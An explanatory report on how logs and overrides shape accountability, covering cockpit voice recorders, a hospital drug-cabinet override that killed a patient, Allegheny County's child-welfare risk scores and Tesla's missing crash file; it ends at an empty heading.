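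On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, but eight people were slightly injured. The airline's manual told crews to pull the recorders' circuit breakers if possible, but nobody did so in time. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that the surviving cockpit audio begins about an hour and 20 minutes after the blowout. The data recorder was intact and held about 68 hours of data.

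Investigators still found the cause because the evidence was on the ground. Boeing workers had opened the plug in the factory and closed it without the four bolts that secure it. Boeing's rules required workers to create a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody did. None of the staff said they knew who had opened the plug.

Overwriting had hampered other investigations too. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew at San Francisco mistakenly lined up with a taxiway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two waiting aircraft. The airline kept using the aircraft, and the voice recorder overwrote the incident before the airline learned how serious it was. The NTSB asked the FAA in 2018 to require 25-hour recorders, and by January 2024 it had counted at least 14 more investigations with the same problem. Lion Air 610's voice recorder held just over two hours, so it no longer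 had the previous evening's flight. A 25-hour recorder would probably have kept what the crew on that earlier flight said as they worked out how to stop the automatic trim.

International standards and European rules have required 25 hours on large new airliners built since January 2021. The United States took longer. Congress passed a law in May 2024, and the FAA issued its own rule in February 2026. An August 2026 notice, the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, sets out the deadlines:

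- Airliners built since 16 May 2025 must already have one.
- Existing airliners must have one by 16 May 2030.
- Other newly built aircraft that must carry a voice recorder come under the rule in February 2027 or February 2029, mostly depending on their weight.

The FAA estimated that the longer-duration recorder adds at most $5,209 to the price of a new aircraft. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs more, since a new unit starts at around $25,000.

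Pilots' unions objected to the rule on privacy grounds. They feared leaks and discipline, and some commenters worried that investigators would examine recordings from earlier, unrelated flights. The FAA replied that its rules bar it from using the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. But it said it has no power over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, which leaves a fair part of the pilots' objection unanswered.

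### A recorder for robots

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed giving robots and other autonomous systems their own version of the flight data recorder. It would continuously store the robot's sensor data and relevant information about its internal state. The paper argued that investigators would need the recorder to discover how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without one.

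The device is fairly simple. Winfield later described it as a data logger and compared it to the event data recorders in cars. By May 2022, a project called RoboTIPS had tested versions for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, and drafted an open standard, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). The draft standard does not require manufacturers to fit the device.

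Copying the rest of the aviation system would be harder. A robot's owner or maker could hold its recorder, as Fujitsu held Horizon's archive, unless the law gave an independent investigator the right to open it. Designers of recorders for AI agents face the same problem. They would also have to decide what to store. The recorder on Lion Air's evening flight did not store the use of the cut-out switches, so KNKT had to infer it from a stabiliser that did not move.

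## The emergency override on a Vanderbilt hospital drug cabinet

At 2.59 p.m. on 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee, used the emergency override on an automated drug cabinet and took out the wrong drug. Her patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, died early the next morning. The cabinet, which contains no AI, recorded the override to the minute, and its log helped prosecutors convict Vaught in 2022. The hospital had the log all along, but regulators learned of the error only after an anonymous tip in 2018.

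### How the cabinet checks a request

Dispensing cabinets are computerised sets of locked drawers, and almost every US hospital uses them. Normally a doctor enters an order in the patient's electronic record and a pharmacist reviews it. The drug then appears on the cabinet's menu for that patient, and a nurse selects it to open the drawer. The cabinet only compares the request with what a doctor has ordered and a pharmacist has approved, and does not assess whether the drug is suitable.

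An emergency may leave no time for that review. The override lets a nurse search for a drug by name and remove it before a pharmacist has seen an order. Vanderbilt's policy allowed this when a delay would harm the patient. For example, doctors sometimes need a muscle-paralysing drug to quickly put a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. The same drug stops a patient without a ventilator from breathing, and the patient may remain fully conscious.

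### What happened to Charlene Murphey

The fullest account is the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), an inspection report for the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for much of the care in American hospitals. Murphey came to the hospital on 24 December with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was stable and went to radiology for a scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative.

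The radiology nurses would not give Murphey the drug because they thought she would need monitoring afterwards. A technician told the inspectors that Murphey's nurse had said monitoring would not be necessary. Vaught, who was helping other nurses that day and training a new one, agreed to go and give the drug.

Vaught could not find Versed on Murphey's menu. A pharmacist had approved it ten minutes earlier, but the cabinet listed drugs by generic name, which for Versed is midazolam. She switched to the override, typed "VE" while talking to the trainee, and chose the first result, which was vecuronium, a paralysing drug.

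| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2.47 p.m. | Doctor's order for Versed entered | Cabinet report |
| 2.49 p.m. | Pharmacist approves it | Cabinet report |
| 2.59 p.m. | Vaught removes vecuronium by override | Cabinet report |
| Unknown | Vaught injects it | No time or dose recorded |
| 3.29 p.m. | Staff call the emergency team | Hospital's timeline |
| 1.07 a.m. | Murphey dies | Medical record |

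Accounts of the warnings differ. The hospital's safety team told the inspectors that one window warned the drug was not on the patient's menu, and a red box said overrides were for urgent orders. Prosecutors counted at least five warnings or pop-ups about a paralysing drug, according to KFF Health News' *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry*. The difference matters because a nurse who often used overrides would have seen the general warnings many times before.

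Vaught's failure to notice the wrong drug was harder to excuse once she had the vial. Its red cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT", and it held a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. She read the mixing instructions on the back but did not check the name on the front.

The nurse gave the injection and left. Staff could see Murphey on a camera while she waited, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. One technician guessed that she was alone for about 30 minutes before a porter found her unresponsive. The emergency team restarted her heart, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen.

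Nobody entered the injection in Murphey's medical record. Vaught said a manager had told her that the hospital's new records system would capture it automatically. Radiology did not yet have the barcode scanners that other departments used to check a drug against the order and record its use. The hospital kept the vial and two syringes labelled as salt water, but the inspectors could not work out how much vecuronium Murphey had received.

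### How common overrides were

Vaught told the state nursing board that she and her colleagues used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids. She said Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. In *Criminalization of Human Error and a Guilty Verdict* (2022), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a non-profit that collects reports of drug errors, puts the number at almost two dozen, made by various nurses.

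Vaught blamed the new records system, which Vanderbilt had introduced that November. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurse's criminal case shows risks of regular health tech overrides* reported that, according to her lawyer, the system, the cabinets and the pharmacy were not exchanging information in time. A nurse with a valid order might therefore not find the drug on the cabinet's menu. Ethan Gulley, a former Vanderbilt nurse called by the prosecution, testified that all the hospital's nurses had faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get round them.

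The hospital's medication safety officer, Terry Bosen, disagreed about the timing, testifying that Vanderbilt had fixed the technical faults weeks before Murphey's death (Advisory Board, 2022). If both Bosen and Vaught were right, the nurses caring for Murphey were still using overrides about seven times a day after the repair. Perhaps the repair was incomplete, or the nurses kept using the override out of habit.

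By the time of the trial, Vanderbilt had neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread, so nobody outside the hospital could say how Murphey's case compared with others. Somebody could have found out by counting the overrides in the log.

### Who learned of the error

Vaught told the doctors about the mix-up that afternoon, as soon as another nurse noticed the name on the vial. A safety notice went out within the hospital on 3 January 2018, and Vaught told the inspectors that she was dismissed the same day. In March the hospital stopped nurses from using the override to take vecuronium.

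KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that Vanderbilt did not tell state or federal regulators about the error, although the law required it to. When inspectors asked why, the hospital's regulatory officer said the death should have been reported. The risk management department had thought the state's reporting rules covered events such as abuse, fires and strikes, and did not think they applied to this death.

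The county medical examiner, who investigates unnatural deaths, did not take the case either. According to KFF Health News, the hospital said Murphey had died of natural causes and did not mention vecuronium. In the inspection report, however, an official in the examiner's office said a doctor had mentioned a possible medication error but called it hearsay. Nothing in the medical record supported this, and a scan had confirmed the bleeding in Murphey's brain, so the office declined the case. The cabinet's log would have provided evidence of the error, but the office had no reason to know about it.

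The hospital's director of clinical risk management said that staff had told the family at once of a possible medication error. The hospital later settled with the family out of court. Such a settlement can spare a family a long lawsuit, but this one also barred the relatives, who knew more about the death than anyone else outside the hospital, from discussing it publicly.

After the tip, inspectors arrived unannounced on 31 October 2018, ten months after Murphey died. The federal agency threatened to end the hospital's agreement with Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, on 9 December unless the hospital fixed the problems (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt’s Medicare contract after fatal medication error*). The agency accepted the hospital's correction plan on 29 November.

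The state did not penalise Vanderbilt. Ramona Smith, an agent of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation, testified that the health department believed the hospital "carried a heavy burden of responsibility". A department lawyer had said that the department could discipline a hospital only for gross negligence. The department had also closed its case against Vaught without action, but it reopened her case, and the nursing board revoked her licence.

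### The case against Vaught

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and made the override central to the charge. An expert witness compared her to a drunk driver, and prosecutors argued that she had ignored a series of warnings, failed to notice that the drug was a powder and walked away from a patient she had just injected.

Vaught did not dispute that she had taken the wrong drug. The cabinet's log recorded the time, the drug and the use of the override, but much of the other evidence came from Vaught herself, including which two letters she had typed into the cabinet. Jurors watched a two-hour recording of her interview with state investigators. On 25 March 2022 they convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult and criminally negligent homicide, a lesser charge than reckless homicide.

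ISMP objected strongly. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk, and ISMP argued that Vaught had probably not seen one, since nurses at her hospital used overrides every day. It also listed failures by the hospital. The cabinet offered a paralysing drug after a user typed two letters and could not search brand and generic names together, and the hospital did not keep the drug in a sealed box. ISMP had received reports of the same mix-up elsewhere, including cases in which a nurse typed "VE" for Versed. It feared that staff would stop reporting errors if their admissions could be used to convict them.

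This argument is persuasive about the override. A nurse who has to break a rule to get a bag of fluids will not treat breaking it as dangerous. The jury may have partly agreed, since it rejected the recklessness charge, and criminal negligence does not require proof that the defendant knew of the risk. But daily overrides do not explain why Vaught failed to read the name on the vial. ISMP's fear about reporting is plausible but was only a prediction at that stage.

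The judge sentenced Vaught to three years' probation and said the conviction would be expunged if she completed it, Daily Nurse reported. A state appeals court refused to restore her licence in March 2025. According to the headline of Farmer (2026), *Nurse convicted in patient’s death*, Vaught has since turned the error into a cautionary tale.

### Emergency access to patient files

Hospitals have the same problem with medical records, because a doctor in an emergency department may need the file of an unconscious patient whom nobody there has treated. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, therefore requires hospitals to have a procedure for accessing electronic health information in an emergency. It also requires them to record activity in the systems that hold this information and to review those records regularly, but it does not define how many emergency uses are excessive.

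The Norwegian study mentioned earlier, in which staff authorised themselves to open about half the records, shows how the arrangement can fail. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg, who published it in 2006, concluded that such access was too frequent and widespread to count as an exception. Auditing the log for misuse was not feasible because it was so large and so many of its entries were uninformative. But some staff gave reasons that helped identify ordinary permissions they needed and did not have. The study is 20 years old, so it cannot show how common the problem is today.

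A drug cabinet needs more checks before an override than a patient record system does, because nobody can undo an injection. With patient records, a hospital can discover days later that someone has been reading a neighbour's file, and the fear of being caught may deter others.

### Rules for an override

An override should open only what an emergency requires. Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from its override list but kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, because it judged that a delay could be more dangerous than a mix-up. In November 2018, inspectors watched a pharmacist type "RO" and open a drawer containing three vials. The hospital was probably right to keep one paralysing drug on the list, but could have made it harder to take by mistake. Under the correction plan, staff had to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find any paralysing drug. Some hospitals keep these drugs in a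 sealed kit for inserting breathing tubes, which is quick to open and hard to confuse with a sedative.

Staff should also have to give a reason for each override. Vaught would have had to describe a sedative for a nervous patient as an emergency, and that might have made her stop and call the pharmacy. But if nurses have to give a reason for every bag of fluids, they will soon type anything, so hospitals first have to fix the normal process for getting drugs from the cabinet.

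The cabinet could alert a pharmacist as soon as someone uses the override for a dangerous drug. At 2.59 p.m. a pharmacist could have seen that Murphey had an approved order for midazolam and none for vecuronium. The pharmacist would have had little time to act, since Vaught thought she had reached radiology in five minutes or less. Even a late alert could have helped the emergency team, who did not know they were treating a paralysed patient. Vanderbilt stocked a drug that reverses the paralysis, though mainly in its operating rooms.

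Finally, someone has to review the overrides afterwards. Inspectors at another American hospital found no system to stop staff from overriding warnings and withdrawing large doses of sedatives and opioids, a failure that affected all 27 patients whose records they checked. A reviewer should look for patterns as well as individual mistakes. Twenty overrides for one patient in three days suggest a fault in the cabinet's menu more than carelessness by nurses. If a patient has died, the findings should also go to a regulator. Vanderbilt's review led to changes there, but other hospitals with the same cabinets could not learn from it until the federal report came out.

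### What has changed in the cabinets

The main change is simple: nurses have to type more letters. Suppose a cabinet lists only generic names and a nurse is looking for Versed:

| Letters typed | Possible matches |
|---|---|
| VE | vecuronium, verapamil |
| VER | verapamil |
| VERSE | none |

Requiring nurses to type three letters of a drug's name would probably have saved Murphey, but a search for "VER" still brings up verapamil, a heart drug. Another nurse confused verapamil with Versed two years later, after searching by the first few letters during an override. If the nurse has to type five letters of "Versed", the search finds nothing, and the nurse has to look up the generic name or ask a pharmacist. ISMP recommends five letters because few cabinets hold two drugs that share their first five.

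Manufacturers were slow to require staff to type more letters when searching for a drug. In spring 2022, KFF Health News' *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away* reported that BD, one of the two main suppliers, had raised its default minimum to three letters in 2019 and planned to raise it to five later in 2022. Omnicell, the other, had offered a five-letter search since 2020 but left it off by default, so its cabinets still accepted a single letter. KFF Health News found seven more mix-ups or near misses since Vaught's arrest in 2019 in which staff had typed three letters or fewer. The true number is probably much higher, since hospitals do not have to report most drug mix-ups.

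The longer search can delay staff who misspell a drug's name. Ballad Health, a chain of 21 hospitals, found that some staff spelled morphine with an F, and it had to put up reminders of how to spell tranexamic acid, which helps stop bleeding. Michelle Lehner, a nurse near Atlanta, spent almost 20 minutes looking for an anti-inflammatory called Solu-Medrol because she had left out the hyphen. She eventually took the drug from an unpowered cart kept for power cuts, which has no automatic log.

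## Child-welfare risk scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a computer model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20, and the highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides them. It is a simple form of AI because it learned from past cases how much weight to give each fact about a family. The county kept the scores and its staff's decisions and let outside researchers compare them, which Vanderbilt never did with its drug cabinet overrides. But parents and their lawyers cannot see the scores.

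### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. The tool affects decisions on the other reports, which mostly allege neglect and made up 11,751 of the county's 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A screener takes the call, looks up the family's history, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides.

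The tool draws on a county database that combines records from 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and the county jail. The first version, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, used more than 100 facts about the people named in a report. Race is not one of them, though the county acknowledges that others, such as criminal history, are correlated with it. The second version stopped using public benefits records and added birth records, and a third version followed in 2019.

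The score estimates how likely a judge is to remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates, not how likely somebody is to hurt the child. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. According to the county, 70% of the time the first version gave a higher score to a child who later entered foster care than to one who did not. Guessing would achieve 50%. If a report involves two children who score 12 and 16, staff see only the 16.

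Under the current rules (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), if the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the household, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number. An investigation is then the default, and a supervisor must explicitly approve closing the report. A "low-risk protocol" notice recommends closing the report, but staff can investigate without special approval.

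The county had good reason to try something new in 2016. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), screeners already had access to the records the new model would use, but the county gave them little guidance on how to use those records and could not check whether they had looked at them. When researchers scored old reports with the model, they found that staff had closed about a quarter of the highest-risk ones and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

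### How often supervisors disagreed

The county says it documents and reviews each override of a high-risk flag, and that screeners cannot alter the stored scores. Under the first version, when the flag was called a "mandatory screen-in", the county investigated these shares of reports:

| Score category | Reports investigated |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |

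Supervisors closed almost four in ten of the reports that were supposed to require an investigation. An older web page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still states that the county must investigate such reports.

Estimates of the override rate differ by source. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that supervisors had closed the reports of only 21.0% of flagged children. They counted children rather than reports and used recalculated scores, and the county later told them that the files they had used contained errors.

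### When the tool showed the wrong score

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine even when other information suggests it is wrong. It can lead people to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm (an omission error) or to act on a false alarm (a commission error). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes.

Between August 2016 and December 2017, a software fault accidentally gave child-protection staff some wrong scores, which would be unethical to do deliberately as a test. Some database queries wrongly returned zero. For example, if a father had been in jail twice and his daughter had already spent time in foster care, the screener could read this in the family's records, but the tool might miss all of it and show a 12 instead of a 19.

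In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the score each report should have received and compared it with the score shown on screen. Their sample was 11,802 reports, with 27,575 entries for individual children. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those about families already under investigation. Nobody could reproduce the fault afterwards, so the study was possible only because the county had stored the scores its staff saw.

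Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the others. The two rates would have been equal if staff had simply followed the displayed score. Staff seem to have chosen the right reports, since investigators, who never saw the scores, opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

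Staff were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 66% of all reports that showed the mandatory flag, and 57% of those that showed it by mistake. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated those with inflated scores about as often as those with correct ones. There is therefore good evidence that staff avoided omission errors, but weaker evidence that they avoided commission errors, which can lead to unwarranted investigations of families. Staff may have had less chance of spotting inflated scores because some of the mismatches arose when information about the adults in a case changed later, for example when staff identified a different person as the alleged perpetrator.

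The researchers also thought it helped that staff could still open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. Staff hired later may rely on the tool more. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault sooner, but it might also have persuaded staff to stop checking the records themselves. The fault lasted more than a year, even though in county surveys during the first few months, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% said they often did.

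Some screeners felt pressure to agree with the tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the county's staff for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. According to the county's summary of the study, some staff were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. They also knew so little about how the tool calculated its scores that they reran it with slightly different data to see what changed.

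More recent research provides evidence against automation bias. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and rarely changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool put too much weight on a family's past and lacked context.

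*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field experiment in Larimer County, Colorado, that gave staff access to a similar tool's scores for some reports and not others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of this work, access to the scores reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries, perhaps because it let staff concentrate on other details of the allegation. A score can therefore be useful even when staff do not follow it.

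### Racial disparities with and without the workers

More than half of the neglect reports that Allegheny County investigates involve a Black child, although only 13.5% of its population is Black. Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's actual decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone, with the county investigating every report that scored 15 or more and closing the rest.

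The original paper found a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children under the tool alone, and 9 points under the workers' decisions. Days before its publication, the county told the researchers that an identifier in their files contained errors, and sent new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work with 35,697 entries for children reported after the tool's introduction:

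| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held in the new data, but the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than the workers did not. The tool's accuracy was 51.0% against the workers' 46.5% in the original data, and 48.4% against 50.4% in the new data. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

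Some of the gap may also reflect a stricter rule. The original paper chose 15 as the threshold partly because the imaginary rule would then investigate about as many children as the workers did. In the corrected data, it would investigate 58% of all children, well above the workers' rate for either group. But the original paper found a larger gap under the tool alone at every threshold it tried from 10 to 20. The flag the county actually used was also uneven, covering 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children in the corrected data.

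To find out why workers disagreed with the tool, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. The workers described considering the whole report and adjusting for information the tool could not take into account. They overrode the tool in both directions, and investigated some Black families who would not have been investigated based on the tool alone.

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the tool-alone comparison as "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to work without people. They compared decisions before and after its introduction, using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Reports involving Black children had been 11 points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by about 3 points, mostly among high-risk reports. It also reduced the gap in how often children were removed from home. Two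 of the three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool, which is a reason for some caution.

Both findings can be true, because workers using the tool may make fairer decisions than either the workers or the tool would alone. The size of the improvement is less certain, since the corrected data from Stapleton and colleagues show almost no change after the tool was introduced, though those data cover a much shorter period and count children rather than reports.

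These results mainly concern earlier versions of the tool. The glitch study and the work by Cheng and colleagues examined the first version, and the data in the 2026 paper end in September 2019, about two months after the third version came into use. Privacy rules also limited what researchers could check. The state requires counties to delete reports after a set time. This protects families from old accusations, but it meant that Rittenhouse and colleagues had no abuse reports from before 2015 for comparison.

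### What parents and their lawyers can see

Only screeners and supervisors see the score. Courts and investigators do not, so it cannot directly influence how investigators view the family. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, an Associated Press (AP) story from April 2022, reported that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the score either. Family courts seal their records, so AP could not identify any family that the tool had flagged for a mandatory investigation.

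Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who defends parents, told AP that many people do not know the county uses the tool, and argued that families should have everything in their file. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes the case of two parents, Andrew and Lauren, which the county took to family court in November 2021. Andrew later hired Frank to help regain custody of their daughter.

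The county says it restricts access to the score to prevent stigma. A high score is only a prediction, and someone who sees it might treat a parent as guilty. This is a good reason to keep the score from investigators, but a weaker reason to keep it from the parents, whom the policy is meant to protect. Privacy would be a better argument, because the score draws on records about everyone named in the report, and a full breakdown could reveal one parent's psychiatric treatment to the other. But the county could release the score without the breakdown. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Ethical Analysis* (2017) said that privacy was not a relevant concern with the tool, partly because screeners could already open all the data it used.

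Larimer County, by contrast, planned to share scores with families if it adopted its tool. Thad Paul, a manager there, told AP that "it is unethical not to share the score with families". European Union law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI.

Keeping the score secret matters most when it is wrong. Parents whom the county investigated because of a false flag in 2017 could not have discovered the mistake from their own file, even though researchers could later study it in the county's data. Parents could not always find a mistake from the score alone, because they would also need to know which records produced it, but knowing the score would give a lawyer a reason to ask about those records.

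### The disability complaint and the county's reply

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that analyses evidence of rights abuses, audited the tool in 2023. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that technical design choices can work as policy decisions. For example, the county's choice of 18 as the threshold determines how many families face an investigation by default.

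The audit found that a family's use of county mental health and other behavioural health services could add up to three points to a child's score, ABC 17 News reported. Three points would raise a score of 15 to the threshold of 18. The auditors warned that such indicators have the effect of "casting permanent suspicion" on families and give them no recourse (quoted in HRDAG, 2023). They asked the county and the tool's designers to comment on their paper but never received a response, according to the ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families*.

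In response to criticism, the county told AP that staff can always override the tool and called research that considered the tool alone "hypothetical". It also published a response saying that AP's story contained several inaccuracies. In its 2019 answers to common questions, the county said that a score changes as the underlying records change, and that using a service does not automatically raise it. In its 2024 review, the county argued that the tool has improved decisions and reduced racial disparities, and that many of the concerns raised by parents, lawyers and social workers in one study did not appear justified.

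The research supports part of this reply. Staff do override the tool, and some evidence suggests that racial gaps narrowed after the county introduced it. But an average improvement does not help a parent whose records are wrong or misleading. The same review calls transparency the most important principle when introducing any technology, and the county has been unusually open with researchers.

In January 2023 AP reported that the US Justice Department had been examining whether the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities (WESA, *Child welfare algorithm used by Allegheny County DHS faces Justice Department scrutiny*, 2023). Frank said she had also filed a complaint with the department (Fortune, 2023). The tool was still in use in October 2026, when the county said on its website that it helped staff decide whether to investigate a family or offer less intrusive support.

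## Crash records from Tesla and Cruise cars

Cars with self-driving features record what their cameras and sensors detect, and after a crash the manufacturer may receive a copy within minutes. Police, regulators and families usually have to ask the manufacturer for it. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla told the victim's family that it had never received the car's crash file, although the file was on its servers. After a crash in San Francisco in 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise omitted the worst part of the crash from its report to the federal regulator. Both companies' cars used AI to interpret the road.

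### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which could steer and control the car's speed but required the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

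McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode cruise control's braking but not Autopilot's steering. In a motion to overturn the later verdict, Tesla (2025) listed one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before impact, including a warning that cruise control would not brake while McGee's foot was on the pedal.

### How the crash file went missing

Tesla calls its crash file a snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom, explains what normally happens to one:

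1. The car's computer packs its data about the crash into a single compressed file and sends it wirelessly to Tesla.
2. Tesla's system lists the file in an index under the identity number of the car's Autopilot computer.
3. The system unpacks the file and spreads the contents across Tesla's servers, with a second index by trip.
4. Staff find the data through either index and can turn them into a video of what the car detected and did.

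McGee's car sent its snapshot to Tesla within about three minutes. It then "unlinked" its own copy, according to trial testimony in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*. Unlinking a file removes it from a computer's directory but leaves the contents on the memory chip until something overwrites them. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, citing The Washington Post, reported that unlinking was standard practice for Tesla's cars at the time. The deletion was therefore not suspicious in itself, but it left Tesla with the only easily readable copy.

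| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | The car sends the snapshot to Tesla and marks its own copy for deletion |
| June 2019 | A police investigator takes the car's computers to a Tesla service centre |
| May 2023 | The victims' lawyers start asking Tesla for the crash data |
| May 2024 | Tesla tells the court that it has no more log data |
| August 2024 | The lawyers obtain the computers from the police |
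| 30 October 2024 | Both sides inspect the computers, and the victims' experts go on to recover the snapshot |
| 14 April 2025 | Bloom orders Tesla to pay the costs of the search |

The police had the car's computers for five years but relied on Tesla to read them. Corporal Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol testified that he had asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena. The lawyer said a letter would be enough and told him what to write. Tesla responded with call logs, other data from the touchscreen system and a copy of the owner's manual, but no snapshot.

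Riso then took the computers to the service centre, where a technician said the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had powered up only the touchscreen computer that day. Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer hired by the victims' lawyers, found that the Autopilot computer had started up too.

An aircraft's recorders would have gone to a government investigator, but no one filled that role after the Key Largo crash. The NTSB did not investigate it, as Tesla pointed out before trial in a dispute over witnesses, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*.

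The victims' experts succeeded by copying the whole memory chip, including the parts marked as empty. They found the snapshot's name, its location on Tesla's servers and its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that can confirm whether two copies match. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovers data from wrecked Teslas as a hobby, helped with the search. The hacker found the key data within minutes on a laptop, according to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025). The Spokesman-Review reports that the hacker did not testify.

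### Mistake or concealment

Tesla admitted that it had held the snapshot all along but said it had made an honest mistake. Its staff had searched the two indexes for the car's computer and the trip and found neither, so they concluded that the car had never sent the file. Tesla also said it had no reason to try the "unconventional and untested" recovery methods that the other side's consultant used.

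The victims' lawyers argued that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, and that Tesla had steered Riso away from asking for it. They wanted Bloom either to decide the case in their favour or to treat it as established that Autopilot was defective.

Bloom refused both requests. She was "not persuaded that Tesla willfully withheld information" or that it had deliberately tried to destroy evidence. But she found that Tesla had been negligent in not locating the file promptly, and she made the company pay the lawyers' and experts' fees for recovering and testing the file. In her view, the delay had not damaged the victims' case, since they had all the data three months before the trial.

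Both sides have since overstated this ruling. Tesla says in its motion that the court found no cover-up, but Bloom found only that there was insufficient evidence to prove one, and the standard for proving bad faith is very high. Electrek, which is openly hostile to Tesla over the case, calls the cover-up undeniable. Riso's testimony looks bad for Tesla, but it is also consistent with a lawyer giving the police as little as possible and a technician who had never extracted data from an Autopilot computer.

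It is still unclear why the indexes had no entry for a file that was on the servers. According to a summary by the law firm Singleton Schreiber, David Shoemaker, who manages Tesla's Autopilot software team, testified that somebody had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but could not explain how or why. A log of changes to the indexes could have shown whether anybody had removed the entries, but Bloom's order does not mention one.

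A different judge was harsher in a separate Florida lawsuit. In October 2025 he found that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over testing documents (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla had produced 123,000 pages of them days before the hearing. A later Electrek article attributes this finding to the Benavides case, apparently by mistake, since the judge applied Florida state court rules and Benavides was in federal court.

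### The verdict and the appeal

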